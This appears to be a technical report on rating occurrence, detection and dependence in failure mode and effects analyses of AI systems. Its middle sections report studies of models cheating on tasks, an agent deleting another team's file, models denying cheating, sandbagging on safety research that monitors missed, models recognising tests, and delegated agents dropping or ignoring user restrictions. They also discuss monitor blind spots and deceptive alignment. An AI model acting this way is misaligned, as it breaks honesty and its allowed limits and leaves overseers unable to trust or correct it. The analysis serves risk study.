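At Kim and colleagues' radiotherapy clinic, the first check caught 8 dose calculation errors in 2,358 treatment plans and the second caught 2 more. Each check therefore catches about 75% of these errors, and about 11 errors occurred, one of which probably got past both checks. These figures correspond to ratings of about 6 for both occurrence and detection on the standard scales. A panel from several institutions had agreed on 4.4 for occurrence and 4.7 for detection. Kim and colleagues judged that the difference in occurrence was too large to be due to chance at their clinic, but that the difference in detection was not.

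The method assumes that both checks are equally good, and it fails if the second catches as many errors as the first. It also depends on what staff count as a failure. For wrongly drawn outlines on patients' scans, the ratings from the clinic's data were 10 for both occurrence and detection, while the panel's were 6 and 5. The clinic had recorded even trivial errors, while the panel was thinking of more serious ones. Before counting errors, a team should therefore agree on how serious one must be to be included.

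### Ratings proposed by language models

Several recent studies use language models to rate failure modes. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) used four models to analyse software that plans radiotherapy automatically. The models proposed and rated failure modes. A team of experts then rated the 79 that were new and relevant, without looking at the models' scores during their discussion.

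| Average over 79 failure modes | Language models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Occurrence | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Detection | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| RPN | 110 | 36 |

The models' higher scores are a problem because the models also ranked the failures differently from the experts. Nair and colleagues report a concordance index of 0.53, which means that the models and the experts put roughly 53% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Each participant chose a model and wrote their own prompts, so the study wasn't designed to get consistent ratings. When models proposed the same failure with different RPNs, the researchers kept the higher one, which raised the models' average.

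*AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy, 2026) reports better results from giving language models diagrams of car systems. The models' ratings were 70% to 90% accurate, measured against an expert-validated analysis. The models are therefore a promising source of first drafts, but the result shows agreement with an expert, not with later failures. If the expert misjudged occurrence, as Dean's experts did, a model that reproduces the expert's ratings will repeat the mistake.

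A team can't correct for the models' bias with a fixed adjustment, because the bias varies. Nair's models gave higher scores than the experts, while *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that five models rated cybersecurity risks consistently lower than senior professionals did. Agreement among models doesn't show that their ratings are right, either. In *Artificial Intelligence-Related Risks in Interventional Pulmonology*, five models asked about AI in lung procedures all gave the highest priority to technical errors and over-reliance on the system. None ranked the loss of doctors' skills above third, although 118 specialists had made it their top research priority in an earlier survey. A research priority isn't quite the same as a risk rating, but the contrast is a reason not to treat five models as five independent experts.

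Language models have been more useful for finding failure modes. The 79 failure modes in Nair's study were missing from earlier expert analyses of the same software. The experts then gave the highest RPN, 360, to staff skipping a manual check because they assume the software has done it. Collier, Gruss and Abrahams had found in *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* that a 2023 version of ChatGPT was also better at brainstorming failures than at other parts of the work. Newer models may rate failures better than those in these studies. The maintenance team could test this by asking a model to rate failures whose frequency the team already knows.

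### Keeping the worksheet without the scores

Shebl and colleagues don't recommend abandoning FMEA. One of them shadowed ward pharmacists for two weeks and saw the same main steps that both groups had mapped. They argue that a team benefits from working through a process together and sharing experience of what can fail, and that it doesn't need to score the failures. Scoring can even be counterproductive if people start trying to lower the RPN instead of protecting patients.

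*Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin-Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this view. Small teams in a Finnish children's hospital department analysed eight processes, spending two to four hours on each. They identified 59 failure modes and planned 52 corrective actions, such as a checklist for treatment days and a key user on every shift while a new records system was introduced. With almost as many actions as failure modes, the ranking can't have made much difference to what the teams chose to address. Färlin-Helin and colleagues don't report whether staff carried out the actions or whether failures became less common, and they note that such follow-up is rare.

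Tracing the effects of faults can also correct engineers' beliefs about their own system. Bombarda, Conti and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, simulated 13 faults in an electric bicycle, and for five of them the results contradicted the engineers' expectations. The engineers learned this from the simulation, without an RPN, and discussion alone might not have revealed it.

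This argument is a good defence of the worksheet, but not of the ranking. The maintenance team can discuss all four of its failure modes in an afternoon and may not need scores. But a team with 300 failure modes and a month to work on them has to choose which to address, and if it drops the scores, it will choose by some less visible method.

### More judgements from the same people

The analytic network process would ask these same people for more judgements. To capture dependence with ANP, a team takes each failure mode in turn and compares the others, two at a time, by how strongly they influence it. If each of n failure modes can influence all the others, this takes

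n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2

comparisons. Four failure modes need 12, the same as the number of ratings in the RPN table, but ten need 360 comparisons against 30 ratings. The 36 failure modes on Gilmore and Rowbottom's final list would need 21,420 comparisons against 108 ratings. Real systems have fewer links, which reduces the number, but the team must also judge how much each failure mode matters in its own right.

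The questions are also harder. The maintenance team would have to say how many times more a superseded procedure contributes to wrong work orders than a checker failure does. Dean's experts struggled even with the simpler question of how often a compressor part had failed.

Extra comparisons help catch mistakes because they overlap. If someone judges that F1 matters twice as much as F2, and F2 three times as much as F3, then F1 should matter six times as much as F3, and a different answer reveals a mistake. But this only tests whether one person's judgements are consistent. If everyone on the team remembers last month's failures and forgets last year's, their comparisons can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. The team should therefore have at least two people make the comparisons separately, calculate a ranking from each set, and check whether the same failure modes rank highest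 before combining their answers.

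## Rating occurrence and detection for an AI system

Severity is the easiest of the three ratings to give for an AI system, because engineers can read a wrong answer and work out what would happen if someone acted on it. Occurrence and detection depend on how often the system fails and how often anyone notices, and few teams have counted either. Most published FMEAs of AI systems base these two ratings on assumptions or opinions, or leave them out.

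### Where published ratings come from

Mercolli and colleagues give the fullest example. They analysed a simplified hospital process in which a machine-learning model processes a scan, for instance by marking possible tumours, and physicians review the result before deciding on treatment. Their worksheet lists three causes of a faulty prediction.

| Cause | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | RPN |
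|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Model is not robust (small changes in the scan upset its output) | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Input is outside what the model can handle | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |

The highest RPN in Mercolli and colleagues' analysis, 240, is not based on measurements. They assumed that the model was unreliable because they knew nothing about its robustness, and they warn readers not to reuse their numbers.

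The detection rating of 10 also ignores the chance that physicians will catch the error, because in the first round the team rates the process as if it had no checks. The team then draws a fault tree, a diagram that works back from a harmful outcome to the events that could cause it. In this tree, a faulty output leads to a wrong prescription only if the physicians also miss the error, so Mercolli and colleagues would lower the detection rating in a second round. They don't say by how much, but elsewhere in the worksheet they give a faulty output a detection rating of 2. Using 2 here would cut the RPN from 240 to 48, a large reduction to base on an assumption about how carefully physicians read scans.

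Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, published a template in 2025 for analysing how engineers build a model. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, divides the work into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the finished model. For the data preparation step, for example, the template lists poor handling of missing values as a possible cause of bias in the model and suggests a standard cleaning procedure. Torc filled in the steps, failure modes, causes and controls, but each team has to supply its own numbers for the usual rating columns. Schmitt and colleagues left a worked application for a later paper.

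*Fuzzy Failure Modes Effect and Criticality Analysis of the Procurement Process* (Alshehhi, Cheaitou and Rashid, 2023), a study from the United Arab Emirates, uses ratings from an online survey to rank eleven risks that public bodies face when they buy AI systems. Most are risks to the purchase, such as delays or trouble with a vendor, and all the ways the system itself might malfunction are grouped as one risk. The researchers discarded seven of the 22 survey responses as incomplete or not serious and averaged the other 15.

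They then applied fuzzy logic, which lets a rating belong partly to two neighbouring levels. For example, an average of 5.7 is partly a 5 and mostly a 6. The researchers wrote 1,000 if-then rules, one for each combination of levels, and software combined the results of the applicable rules into a single score. Privacy and security stayed first, integration with existing systems stayed second, and malfunction rose from fourth to third.

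The fuzzy scores look better suited to uncertain ratings than the RPN, but they don't reflect how much the 15 people disagreed. An average of 6 gets the same treatment whether everyone answered 6 or half answered 2 and half answered 10. Most members of a focus group agreed with the final ranking, but the researchers had already shown it to them, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

Other analyses avoid the two difficult ratings, occurrence and detection. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, rate only the severity of twelve failures of AI agents, and describe these ratings as illustrative. All twelve are rated High or Critical, which gives a team little help in ranking them. Their severity criteria include how detectable a failure is before it does harm, so a team that multiplied these ratings by a detection rating would count detectability twice.

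Pan and colleagues left all three ratings out of their table, which is defensible given the available evidence. They note that accounts of AI incidents rarely include the number of times the system was used, so they use these accounts to classify causes, not to calculate rates.

### Why occurrence is hard to rate

Calculating an occurrence rate requires knowing how many times a failure happened and how many chances it had to happen, but incident reports usually include only the number of failures.

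Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, rate likelihood from 1 to 5 in a framework they developed with Singapore's government technology agency. In one example, they give an imaginary agent that builds web apps a 4 for the likelihood of deleting database files, because other coding tools have done so, "although this is relatively rare and not easily reproduced". A 4 for a rare event seems to measure how well known the failure is. The rating matters because, in this example, a company must add controls for any risk that scores at least 3 for both impact and likelihood.

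Records are better for self-driving cars. Companies testing them in California report the miles driven and each time a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 of these events from four companies and found that the companies rank differently by number of events than by events per mile. They could not distinguish the trend in Waymo's rate from zero after allowing for its events being more unevenly spread than chance alone would produce. Without that adjustment, the rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month.

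The team also has to choose the right unit of exposure. On the scale that Alshehhi and colleagues used, an occurrence rating of 6 means both a probability of 1 in 200 and one failure every three months. These match for a task that people do about twice a day. But if technicians ask the maintenance assistant 200 questions a day, a 1-in-200 failure happens about once a day, which the scale rates as 10.

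#### Rates change with the model, the prompt and the task

A failure rate applies only to the system tested. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts, then audited all 1,518 runs for cheating, such as searching the web for a published solution. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% under the basic prompt to 8.5% under the strictest one, although four models cheated more when told not to. Earlier audits found much less cheating. The US standards agency NIST, for example, found it in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

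Models differ from one another even more. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. The cheating rate ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. An occurrence rating for "the agent cheats" is therefore meaningful only for a named model.

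The scenarios matter too, because each model's published rate is an average over all 25. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, but a company whose work resembled that scenario would see cheating nearly every time.

In a different test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). These rates come from cybersecurity tasks and use AISI's own definition of cheating, so they are not a fair basis for ranking these two models against those Gray Swan tested.

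Converting rates to ratings can also hide large differences. The radiotherapy scale that Mercolli and colleagues used gives a 10 to any failure that happens more than 5% of the time. Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in 8.0% of Gray Swan's runs, would get a 10, the same as Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A team can at least keep its own system stable between ratings. Schmitt and colleagues advise against letting a model keep learning after deployment, because it could pick up behaviour nobody has tested. Freezing the model also keeps ratings valid for longer. When the model, prompt or tools change, Pan and colleagues recommend retesting whatever the change might affect.

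#### Attackers and failures nobody has seen

Past rates are a poor guide when attackers choose the inputs. Mercolli and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that outlines the liver on CT scans and had done well on test images. For each pixel, they calculated whether making it slightly brighter or darker would increase the model's error, then changed it by a small amount in that direction:

altered scan = original scan + ε × sign(gradient of the model's error).

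Here ε is small enough that a person can hardly see the change, but the model's outline became clearly worse. The occurrence rating of 3 for a non-robust model assumes that nobody makes such a change on purpose.

Attackers also learn from failure. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of phishing, where the first 100 failed attempts help the attacker design the next one. Treating the attempts as independent, identical trials would underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds. It is therefore better to give deliberate attacks their own rows on the worksheet, so that a rate from ordinary use isn't applied to them.

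Some failures have never been observed. If a team checks n randomly chosen answers and finds no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. After 300 clean answers, the failure could still occur in up to about 1% of answers. To justify the lowest rating on the radiotherapy scale, which means a rate below 0.01%, the team would need about 30,000 clean answers from the same version of the system.

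### Why detection is hard to rate

People catch an error more easily when the output looks wrong. Mercolli and colleagues gave unsuitable input a detection rating of 3 because they expected it to produce output that looked wrong. But a language model's errors often look right. If the maintenance assistant invents a tightening value, the number will probably have the correct units, fall in a plausible range and appear in a well-written sentence.

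Asking the model is not a reliable check either. Pan and colleagues warn that a model's fluent account of its reasoning may not describe how it reached its answer. Axios reports that models in AISI's tests often did not admit to cheating when questioned afterwards.

Many developers therefore use automatic monitors, but these miss failures too. AISI used a language model to review the full record of each run, and tested this monitor on cases of cheating that people had already found. It describes the rates of cheating it measured as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. A missed case makes the failure look rarer and the monitor look more reliable. If a monitor catches 80% of cases and raises no false alarms, a measured rate of 8% means the true rate is 10%.

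A monitor may also fail to detect that a model is doing worse work than it could. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had underperformed in this way on some safety research tasks without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it.

Too many warnings can be as unhelpful as too few. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on an early-stage agent system for auditing company accounts. For each of 100 fictional companies, they ran the system once on clean documents and once on documents with one planted error. The monitors' warnings didn't distinguish the two sets of runs. One stage of the system treated every document as an invoice, a fault that produced about 46 warnings per run with or without a planted error.

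Boston and colleagues used an FMEA-style severity scale to sort the 10,453 warnings from all the runs, and sent 243 of them for human investigation. They didn't rate probability or exposure, because they judged that both require information from deployment. Of the 243 warnings, 220 came from a quirk of the test setup that made the system appear to have skipped documents. This result shows that a team can't give a monitor a good detection rating just because it produces a lot of warnings. It doesn't show that monitors are useless in general, because their system was unusually broken.

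Tests may be misleading if a model recognises them. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a recent model very often considered that it might be in a test. A model can suspect this without changing its behaviour, but unless a team has evidence that its behaviour stays the same, failure rates from tests could be too low, and so could the detection ratings of monitors tried only on test runs.

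### The rating for deceptive alignment

Touzet and colleagues include an FMEA entry for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training but has aims that its developers didn't intend and that it would pursue later. The cause they list is a training process that rewards outputs for tricking human reviewers, and the effect is harmful action that nobody asked for. They describe the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low "by definition". They conclude that the resulting score justifies a significant investment in measuring and reducing the risk.

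On the usual scales, severity and detection would both be 10, so the RPN would be 100 times the occurrence rating. An occurrence rating of 1 would give an RPN of 100, below all four of the maintenance assistant's failure modes, while a rating of 3 would give 300, above all four. The rank therefore depends entirely on the occurrence rating, which has the least evidence of the three ratings.

The detection rating has a different problem because it comes from the meaning of the word "deceptive". A detection rating normally describes a particular check and improves when the check does. This one would stay at 10 however much the developers improved their monitoring, so they couldn't use it to compare two monitors.

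A team could avoid this by describing the failure as observable behaviour, such as "the model does worse work on safety tasks than on matching tasks and doesn't report it". Developers could deliberately train a model to do this, then count how often their monitors caught it. The detection rating might still be 9 or 10, but it would be based on a test. The test would be weaker evidence about a model that hides its behaviour in a way the developers hadn't thought of, so the team should allow for a worse rating than the one it measured.

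Touzet and colleagues are illustrating a technique rather than publishing a finished assessment, and their case for studying deceptive alignment is reasonable. But the score adds nothing to that case, which rests on how bad the outcome would be and how little anyone knows about its likelihood.

### Rating F2 and F3 with ranges

The maintenance team can use evidence to rate occurrence and detection, at least for ordinary failures. The steps below use F2, the unsupported instruction, and F3, the checker's failure to stop a wrong answer. The evidence is invented, like the rest of the example.

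The team first decides what to count. F2 happens when an answer contains an instruction that the retrieved text doesn't support, and F3 happens when the checker approves such an answer. If the checker approves an answer that faithfully copies a superseded procedure, the team doesn't count it as F3, because the checker only compares answers with the retrieved text and can't detect a newer revision.

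The team then chooses one answer as the unit of exposure for both failures. It records the date and the versions of the model, prompt, procedure store and checker. If any of the versions changes, the team reviews the ratings.

It also assigns a range of rates to each occurrence level. Level 1 covers rates below 0.1%, and the upper limit doubles with each level, so level 5 runs from 0.8% to 1.6% and level 10 covers everything above 25.6%.

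To estimate occurrence, two engineers read 500 answers chosen at random from the assistant's real work. They find an unsupported instruction in 6 answers (1.2%), and the checker had approved 5 of those (1.0% of the 500). Both rates fall in level 5, the same as the team's original ratings. Because 5 or 6 cases is a small number, the team also calculates 95% confidence intervals. The interval for F2 is 0.4% to 2.6%, which covers levels 4 to 6, and the interval for F3 is 0.3% to 2.3%, which covers levels 3 to 6.

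F3's level depends on the earlier decisions about counting. The sample also includes 14 answers that copied a superseded procedure, and the checker approved all of them. Counting these as F3 would raise its rate to 3.8%, which is level 7. If the team had measured F3 per unsupported answer instead of per answer, the rate would have been 5 out of 6, or 83%, which is level 10.

For detection, the team uses the scale from Alshehhi and colleagues, on which each level covers a ten-percentage-point range in the chance of missing a failure. The team plants 100 unsupported instructions in an exercise away from live equipment. The checker stops 30 of them, and technicians notice 15 of the remaining 70. The other 55 go undetected, so F2 receives a detection rating of 6.

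The confidence interval for that result runs from about 45% to 65%, or levels 5 to 7. But technicians probably read more carefully in an exercise than on a busy shift. If they had noticed nothing, 70% of the errors would have got through. Level 8 begins at 70%, so the team extends the range to 8.

The only control on F3 is the audit. Auditors read 15% of the approved answers, and the team estimates that they recognise 60% to 100% of the errors in those answers. The audit therefore finds 9% to 15% of F3 failures and misses 85% to 91%, which gives a rating of 9 or 10. If the audit usually happens after a technician has done the job, the rating should be 10, because the audit doesn't catch the error in time.

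| | F2: unsupported instruction | F3: checker passes a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (unchanged) | 7 | 4 |
| Evidence for occurrence | 6 of 500 answers | 5 of 500 answers |
| Occurrence, with range | 5 (4–6) | 5 (3–6) |
| Evidence for detection | 55 of 100 planted errors got through | Audit covers 15% of approved answers |
| Detection, with range | 6 (5–8) | 9 (9–10) |
| RPN, with range | 210 (140–336) | 180 (108–240) |

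The RPN ranges for F2 and F3 overlap, so either could rank higher. The team tries every combination of ratings within the ranges, and F3 ranks above F2 in 22 of the 96.

Some of these combinations are impossible because the checker can't approve more unsupported answers than the model produces, so F3's occurrence rating can't be higher than F2's. That leaves 72 combinations, and F3 ranks first in only 6. In all 6, the two occurrence ratings are equal and F2's detection rating is 5. These counts aren't probabilities, because some combinations are more likely than others, but the team can use them to decide what to measure next. If the team plants more errors and confirms that over half get through, F2 stays first.

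F3's second place is less secure, because with an occurrence rating of 3 its RPN is at most 120, below F4's 135. The team would also need ranges for F1 and F4 before relying on the rest of the order. With many failure modes, there would be too many combinations to list. The team could instead use the simulation method that Touzet and colleagues describe, in which a computer draws random values from each range thousands of times. The team could then count how often each failure mode ranks first.

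These results still depend on how the levels are numbered. Severity-first ordering doesn't, and it would put F2 above F3 in every combination.

F3 also makes F2 harder to detect. Technicians missed 55 (79%) of the 70 planted errors that the checker passed, so F2's detection rating rises from 6 to 8 once F3 has happened.

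## Finding and recording how AI failure modes depend on each other

F3 affects the detection of F2. This is an example of dependence, in which one failure mode changes the likelihood, effect or detectability of another. The maintenance assistant has five forms of dependence.

| Form of dependence | In the maintenance assistant | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| One failure causes another | The superseded procedure (F1) doesn't cover the new seal, so the model makes up a tightening value (F2) | Occurrence of F2 |
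| Two failures share a cause | Nobody updates the equipment list after replacing a pump. The assistant uses the list for searches and for orders, so it retrieves the old pump's procedure (F1) and orders the old pump's parts (F4) | How often F1 and F4 happen together |
| One failure hides another | The checker approves the made-up value (F3), so only the technician can still catch it (F2) | Detection of F2 |
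| One failure worsens another's effect | A wrong order (F4) sends someone to a running pump. The real procedure starts by releasing the pressure, but the model has told them to start by loosening the cover (F2) | Severity of F4 |
| A loop returns to its start | The wrong order (F4) joins the records and makes the old procedure more likely to come up again (F1) | Occurrence of F1, then of whatever F1 causes |

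In a worksheet with one failure per row, the team can describe some of these dependencies in words, for example by writing "superseded procedure" in the cause column for F2. The ratings can't show them, because each is a single number for one failure under average conditions.

Occurrence ratings can miss the effect of a shared cause. Suppose F1 and F4 each affect 1% of jobs. If they are unrelated, both affect the same job about once in 10,000 jobs. If an outdated equipment list always causes them together, both affect the same job once in 100 jobs. The occurrence ratings are the same in either case, but the shared cause leads to 100 times as many jobs with both failures.

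### Evidence that AI failures spread or coincide

Bug reports give some idea of how faults spread through AI agents. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) collected 13,602 issues and pull requests (proposed code changes) from 40 repositories of agent software and analysed a sample of 385 faults. They recorded each fault's type, visible symptom and root cause, then looked for those that often occurred together.

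Some symptoms usually had the same cause. A change in outside software was the root cause of 26 of 28 installation failures. Other symptoms appeared far from where the trouble began. Of 45 crashes from unhandled errors, 19 happened because one part of the program hadn't passed proper information about an error to the next. Weak error handling also hid failures completely, as when the database tool MindsDB didn't report errors from a deletion.

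Shah and colleagues call these propagation patterns, but warn that they show co-occurrence, not causation. Some of the patterns are also weak. Faults in calling the language model appeared as runtime errors 36% of the time, but runtime errors made up 19% of all symptoms anyway. Each record describes a single fault, so the patterns connect a fault only with its own symptom and cause, and a team can't use them to draw an arrow from one failure mode to another.

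*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) counts the separate failures within each report. Of 467 issues and pull requests, 301 contained more than one failure. Failures often turn up together, then, though people sometimes report unrelated problems in one place. The paper also shows why symptoms are a poor guide to causes. An agent that keeps retrying a failed request may be ignoring the error message, or it may be sending a valid request to an outside service that has changed.

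#### Agents that fail on the same tasks

Controlled experiments give stronger evidence. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) had one agent hand its work to another on 18,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy. Ordinary code scored the results, so no language model could bias the scoring. The first agent always ran on the same small Mistral model. The second ran on that model, a different Mistral model, or a Google model, for 6,000 tasks each.

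| Second agent's model | Second fails when first fails | Second fails when first succeeds | Both fail, out of tasks where either fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 92% | 1% | 90% |
| Different model, same company | 97% | 21% | 74% |
| Different model, different company | 87% | 6% | 79% |

When the two agents used the same model, they failed 39.4% and 37.2% of the tasks. If their failures had been independent, they would have overlapped on 14.6% of the tasks, but they overlapped on 36.3%.

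Using a different model weakened the connection, but choosing one from a different company made no consistent further difference. The lower percentage for the other Mistral model in the last column is not good evidence that staying with the same company is better. That model was weaker and failed about half the tasks, including many that the first agent got right, and these extra failures lower the percentage. When Bhardwaj and colleagues used a measure that allows for different failure rates, the gap between the two companies was no longer statistically significant.

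In a handoff, the second agent may fail because it received bad work, so these results could come from one failure causing another. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also tested agents that received the task separately and never saw each other's output. These agents still failed together, and again more often when they shared a model, so they must have had a cause of failure in common. Task difficulty is probably another shared cause, since a task that is hard for one model is often hard for others.

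One result suggests that errors also pass through the handoff. When a stronger model, Grok 4.5, went first, it failed 1.7% of the tasks, and the Mistral agent after it failed only 5.9%. The tasks weren't identical across the runs, but the most likely explanation for such a large drop is that the second agent had correct work to build on.

These were small models on short tasks, so the percentages won't carry over to other systems. The result still matters if the maintenance team considers replacing its checker with a second copy of the language model, because F2 and F3 would then share a cause. Multiplying their separate rates would understate how often a wrong answer gets through.

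#### Violations that grow with delegation

In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a user's restrictions survive as agents delegate work. They wrote 600 office tasks in which the user reserves some actions for later approval and nobody attacks the system or tries to trick it. For example, an agent might have to prepare a batch of payments without issuing them, even though it has the tool to do so.

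A single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, averaged over five models. The rate was 2.7% with one level of supervisors above the workers, 11.7% with two, and 19.8% with three. The number of agents doesn't explain the increase, because networks of up to eight agents without a supervisor never averaged more than 0.8%. But deeper hierarchies also had more handoffs and tool calls, so Xu and colleagues don't attribute the increase to depth alone. The increase also wasn't universal, since GPT-5.6 Sol took reserved actions in at most 1.5% of tasks at any depth.

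Sol's low rate hid another failure. When Sol led a team, it often omitted or weakened the restriction in its instructions to the workers, usually at the first handoff. This did little harm while the workers also ran on Sol. But when Xu and colleagues used GPT-5.4 Nano, a cheaper and less cautious model, for the workers, the rate of reserved actions in supervised teams rose from 1.0% to 24.9%.

The results don't support drawing an arrow from "restriction lost" to "reserved action taken" for every model. With three levels of supervisors, Qwen3.7 Plus took reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, but the restriction was lost or weakened in only 1.3%. A language model judged whether the restriction had survived, and in a comparison with human labels it missed about one in six losses, which is far too few to explain the difference. Most of Qwen's violations must have had another cause. Perhaps the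 workers knew about the restriction and acted anyway.

#### Causing a failure on purpose

The most direct way to find out whether one failure causes another is to produce the first and watch for the second. Pan and colleagues describe a simulation in which researchers injected errors into three parts of a self-driving car's software, two that detect objects and one that works out the car's position. They modelled each part's error rate as

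error rate = the part's own baseline + the errors triggered by other parts.

This model fitted the data better than models that treated the parts as independent. Pan and colleagues would like to do the same for AI agents in real use, but the repository of AI reliability data they used has no suitable logs. Such logs would have to record each failure, how much each agent was used and how the agents were connected.

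### Asking experts about influence

Most teams can't run an experiment for every pair of failure modes, so they ask people who know the system. A common method is DEMATEL (decision-making trial and evaluation laboratory). Experts rate how strongly each failure mode directly influences each of the others, and DEMATEL uses these ratings to estimate total influence, both direct and indirect. *DEMATEL Technique*, a literature review, covers 346 papers on the method from 2006 to 2016.

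Each expert fills in a grid with the same items down the side and across the top. In each cell they rate how strongly the row's item directly influences the column's item, often from 0 (none) to 4 (extremely high). With n items this takes n(n − 1) ratings, so 14 items need 182, while the analytic network process could require 1,092 comparisons. The team then averages the experts' grids.

Suppose the maintenance team arrives at these ratings.

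| Influence of ↓ on → | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1: superseded procedure | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| F2: unsupported instruction | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| F3: checker passes a wrong answer | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| F4: wrong work order | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The next step is to divide every rating by the largest row or column total, which is 5 here. In the resulting scaled matrix X, F1's influence on F2 is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 and F2's influence on F3 is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8.

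Indirect influence comes from multiplying along a chain. F1 has no direct influence on F3, but it influences F3 through F2, by 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The matrix X² contains all such two-step influences, X³ contains the three-step ones, and so on. The total influence T is the sum of them all:

T = X + X² + X³ + … = X(I − X)⁻¹.

I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the exponent −1 means the matrix inverse. The scaling normally makes the contributions of longer chains shrink toward zero, so the sum converges to finite values.

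| Total influence of ↓ on → | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | Influence given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 3.41 |
| F2 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 1.47 | 1.04 | 3.76 |
| F3 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 3.01 |
| F4 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 1.76 |
| **Influence received** | 1.70 | 3.44 | 3.55 | 3.25 | |

An item's prominence, or how connected it is, is the sum of the influence it gives and the influence it receives. F2 is the most prominent, at 7.20. The influence given minus the influence received shows whether an item is mainly a cause or mainly an effect. F1 is the clearest cause, at +1.71, and F4 is the clearest effect, at −1.49.

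This is useful because F1 has the lowest RPN of the four, and the team might otherwise have left it until last. But a failure mode can be important without being prominent. F4 has the lowest prominence of the four but the highest severity, which the grid doesn't include.

The calculation also extrapolates heavily from a few opinions. The scaled direct influences add up to 3.0 and the total influences to 11.9, so about three quarters of the total comes from chains that no expert rated. F1's total influence on F3 is 0.96, higher than any direct influence in the scaled matrix, although the team rated its direct influence on F3 as 0.

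The results also depend on how the scale is numbered, as they did for the RPN. If the levels were numbered 0, 1, 3, 4, 5, F2 would change from a cause (+0.32) to barely an effect (−0.02). A team should therefore trust only large differences, such as the one between F1 and F4.

### Whether the ratings measure causes or opinions

*Navigating ethical minefields* (Jonnala, Thomas and Mishra, 2025) used a version of DEMATEL to study 14 risks of generative AI. Fifteen developers, 15 end users and 15 policymakers filled in the same grid, rating influence on a six-point scale from "no influence" to "very high influence". To allow for uncertainty, the researchers converted each answer to a range of values, then back to a single number before calculating total influence.

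They report that toxic output and improper use were prominent for all three groups. The groups disagreed most about adversarial prompts (inputs designed to make a model misbehave), bias in the training data and bias in the output. Developers tended to see these as technical problems, while users and policymakers associated them with wider social harm. Users and policymakers had very close views on every risk, so nearly all the disagreement was between them and the developers.

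The published numbers don't fully support this account. In the developers' table in *Navigating ethical minefields*, adversarial prompts have by far the highest prominence, about 6.35, compared with 4.18 for toxic output. The text describes the influence of toxic output on improper use as the strongest link in the study, but the table gives it as 0.17, lower than the 0.27 for toxic output's influence on adversarial prompts. The questionnaire's instructions used toxic output and improper use as an example, which may have encouraged people to rate that link highly.

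Other entries are hard to interpret as causes. In the developers' table, copyright infringement has an influence of 0.23 on adversarial prompts, which is higher than the 0.17 for the influence of adversarial prompts on copyright infringement. An adversarial prompt can make a model reproduce a protected song, but it's much less clear how a model's copying would lead people to write adversarial prompts. Part of the 0.23 may come from long chains of other ratings, since every entry in all three tables is above zero.

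These ratings are opinions about causes. They can still be useful, because someone who has repaired a system for years may know its weak points better than anyone could learn them from a log. But experienced people also make mistakes about their own systems, as the electric bicycle's engineers did, and the maths doesn't correct those mistakes. Jonnala and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure or simulate how the risks trigger each other.

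Two groups can disagree without either being wrong, because "how much does this influence that?" can mean two things. Suppose the maintenance team tests F1's influence on F2 by asking the assistant 200 questions with the current procedures in its store, then the same 200 with only superseded ones. The model gives an unsupported instruction in 2 answers the first time and 17 the second. An engineer could reasonably call that a very strong influence, since old procedures make F2 more than eight times as likely.

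But the assistant retrieves a superseded procedure for only about 3% of questions. At those rates, F1 is involved in about a fifth of all unsupported instructions, so another engineer could reasonably call its influence low. The first engineer is rating how much F1 raises the chance of F2, while the second is rating what share of F2 comes from F1. The second meaning is usually more useful for deciding what to fix, so the questionnaire should ask for it explicitly.

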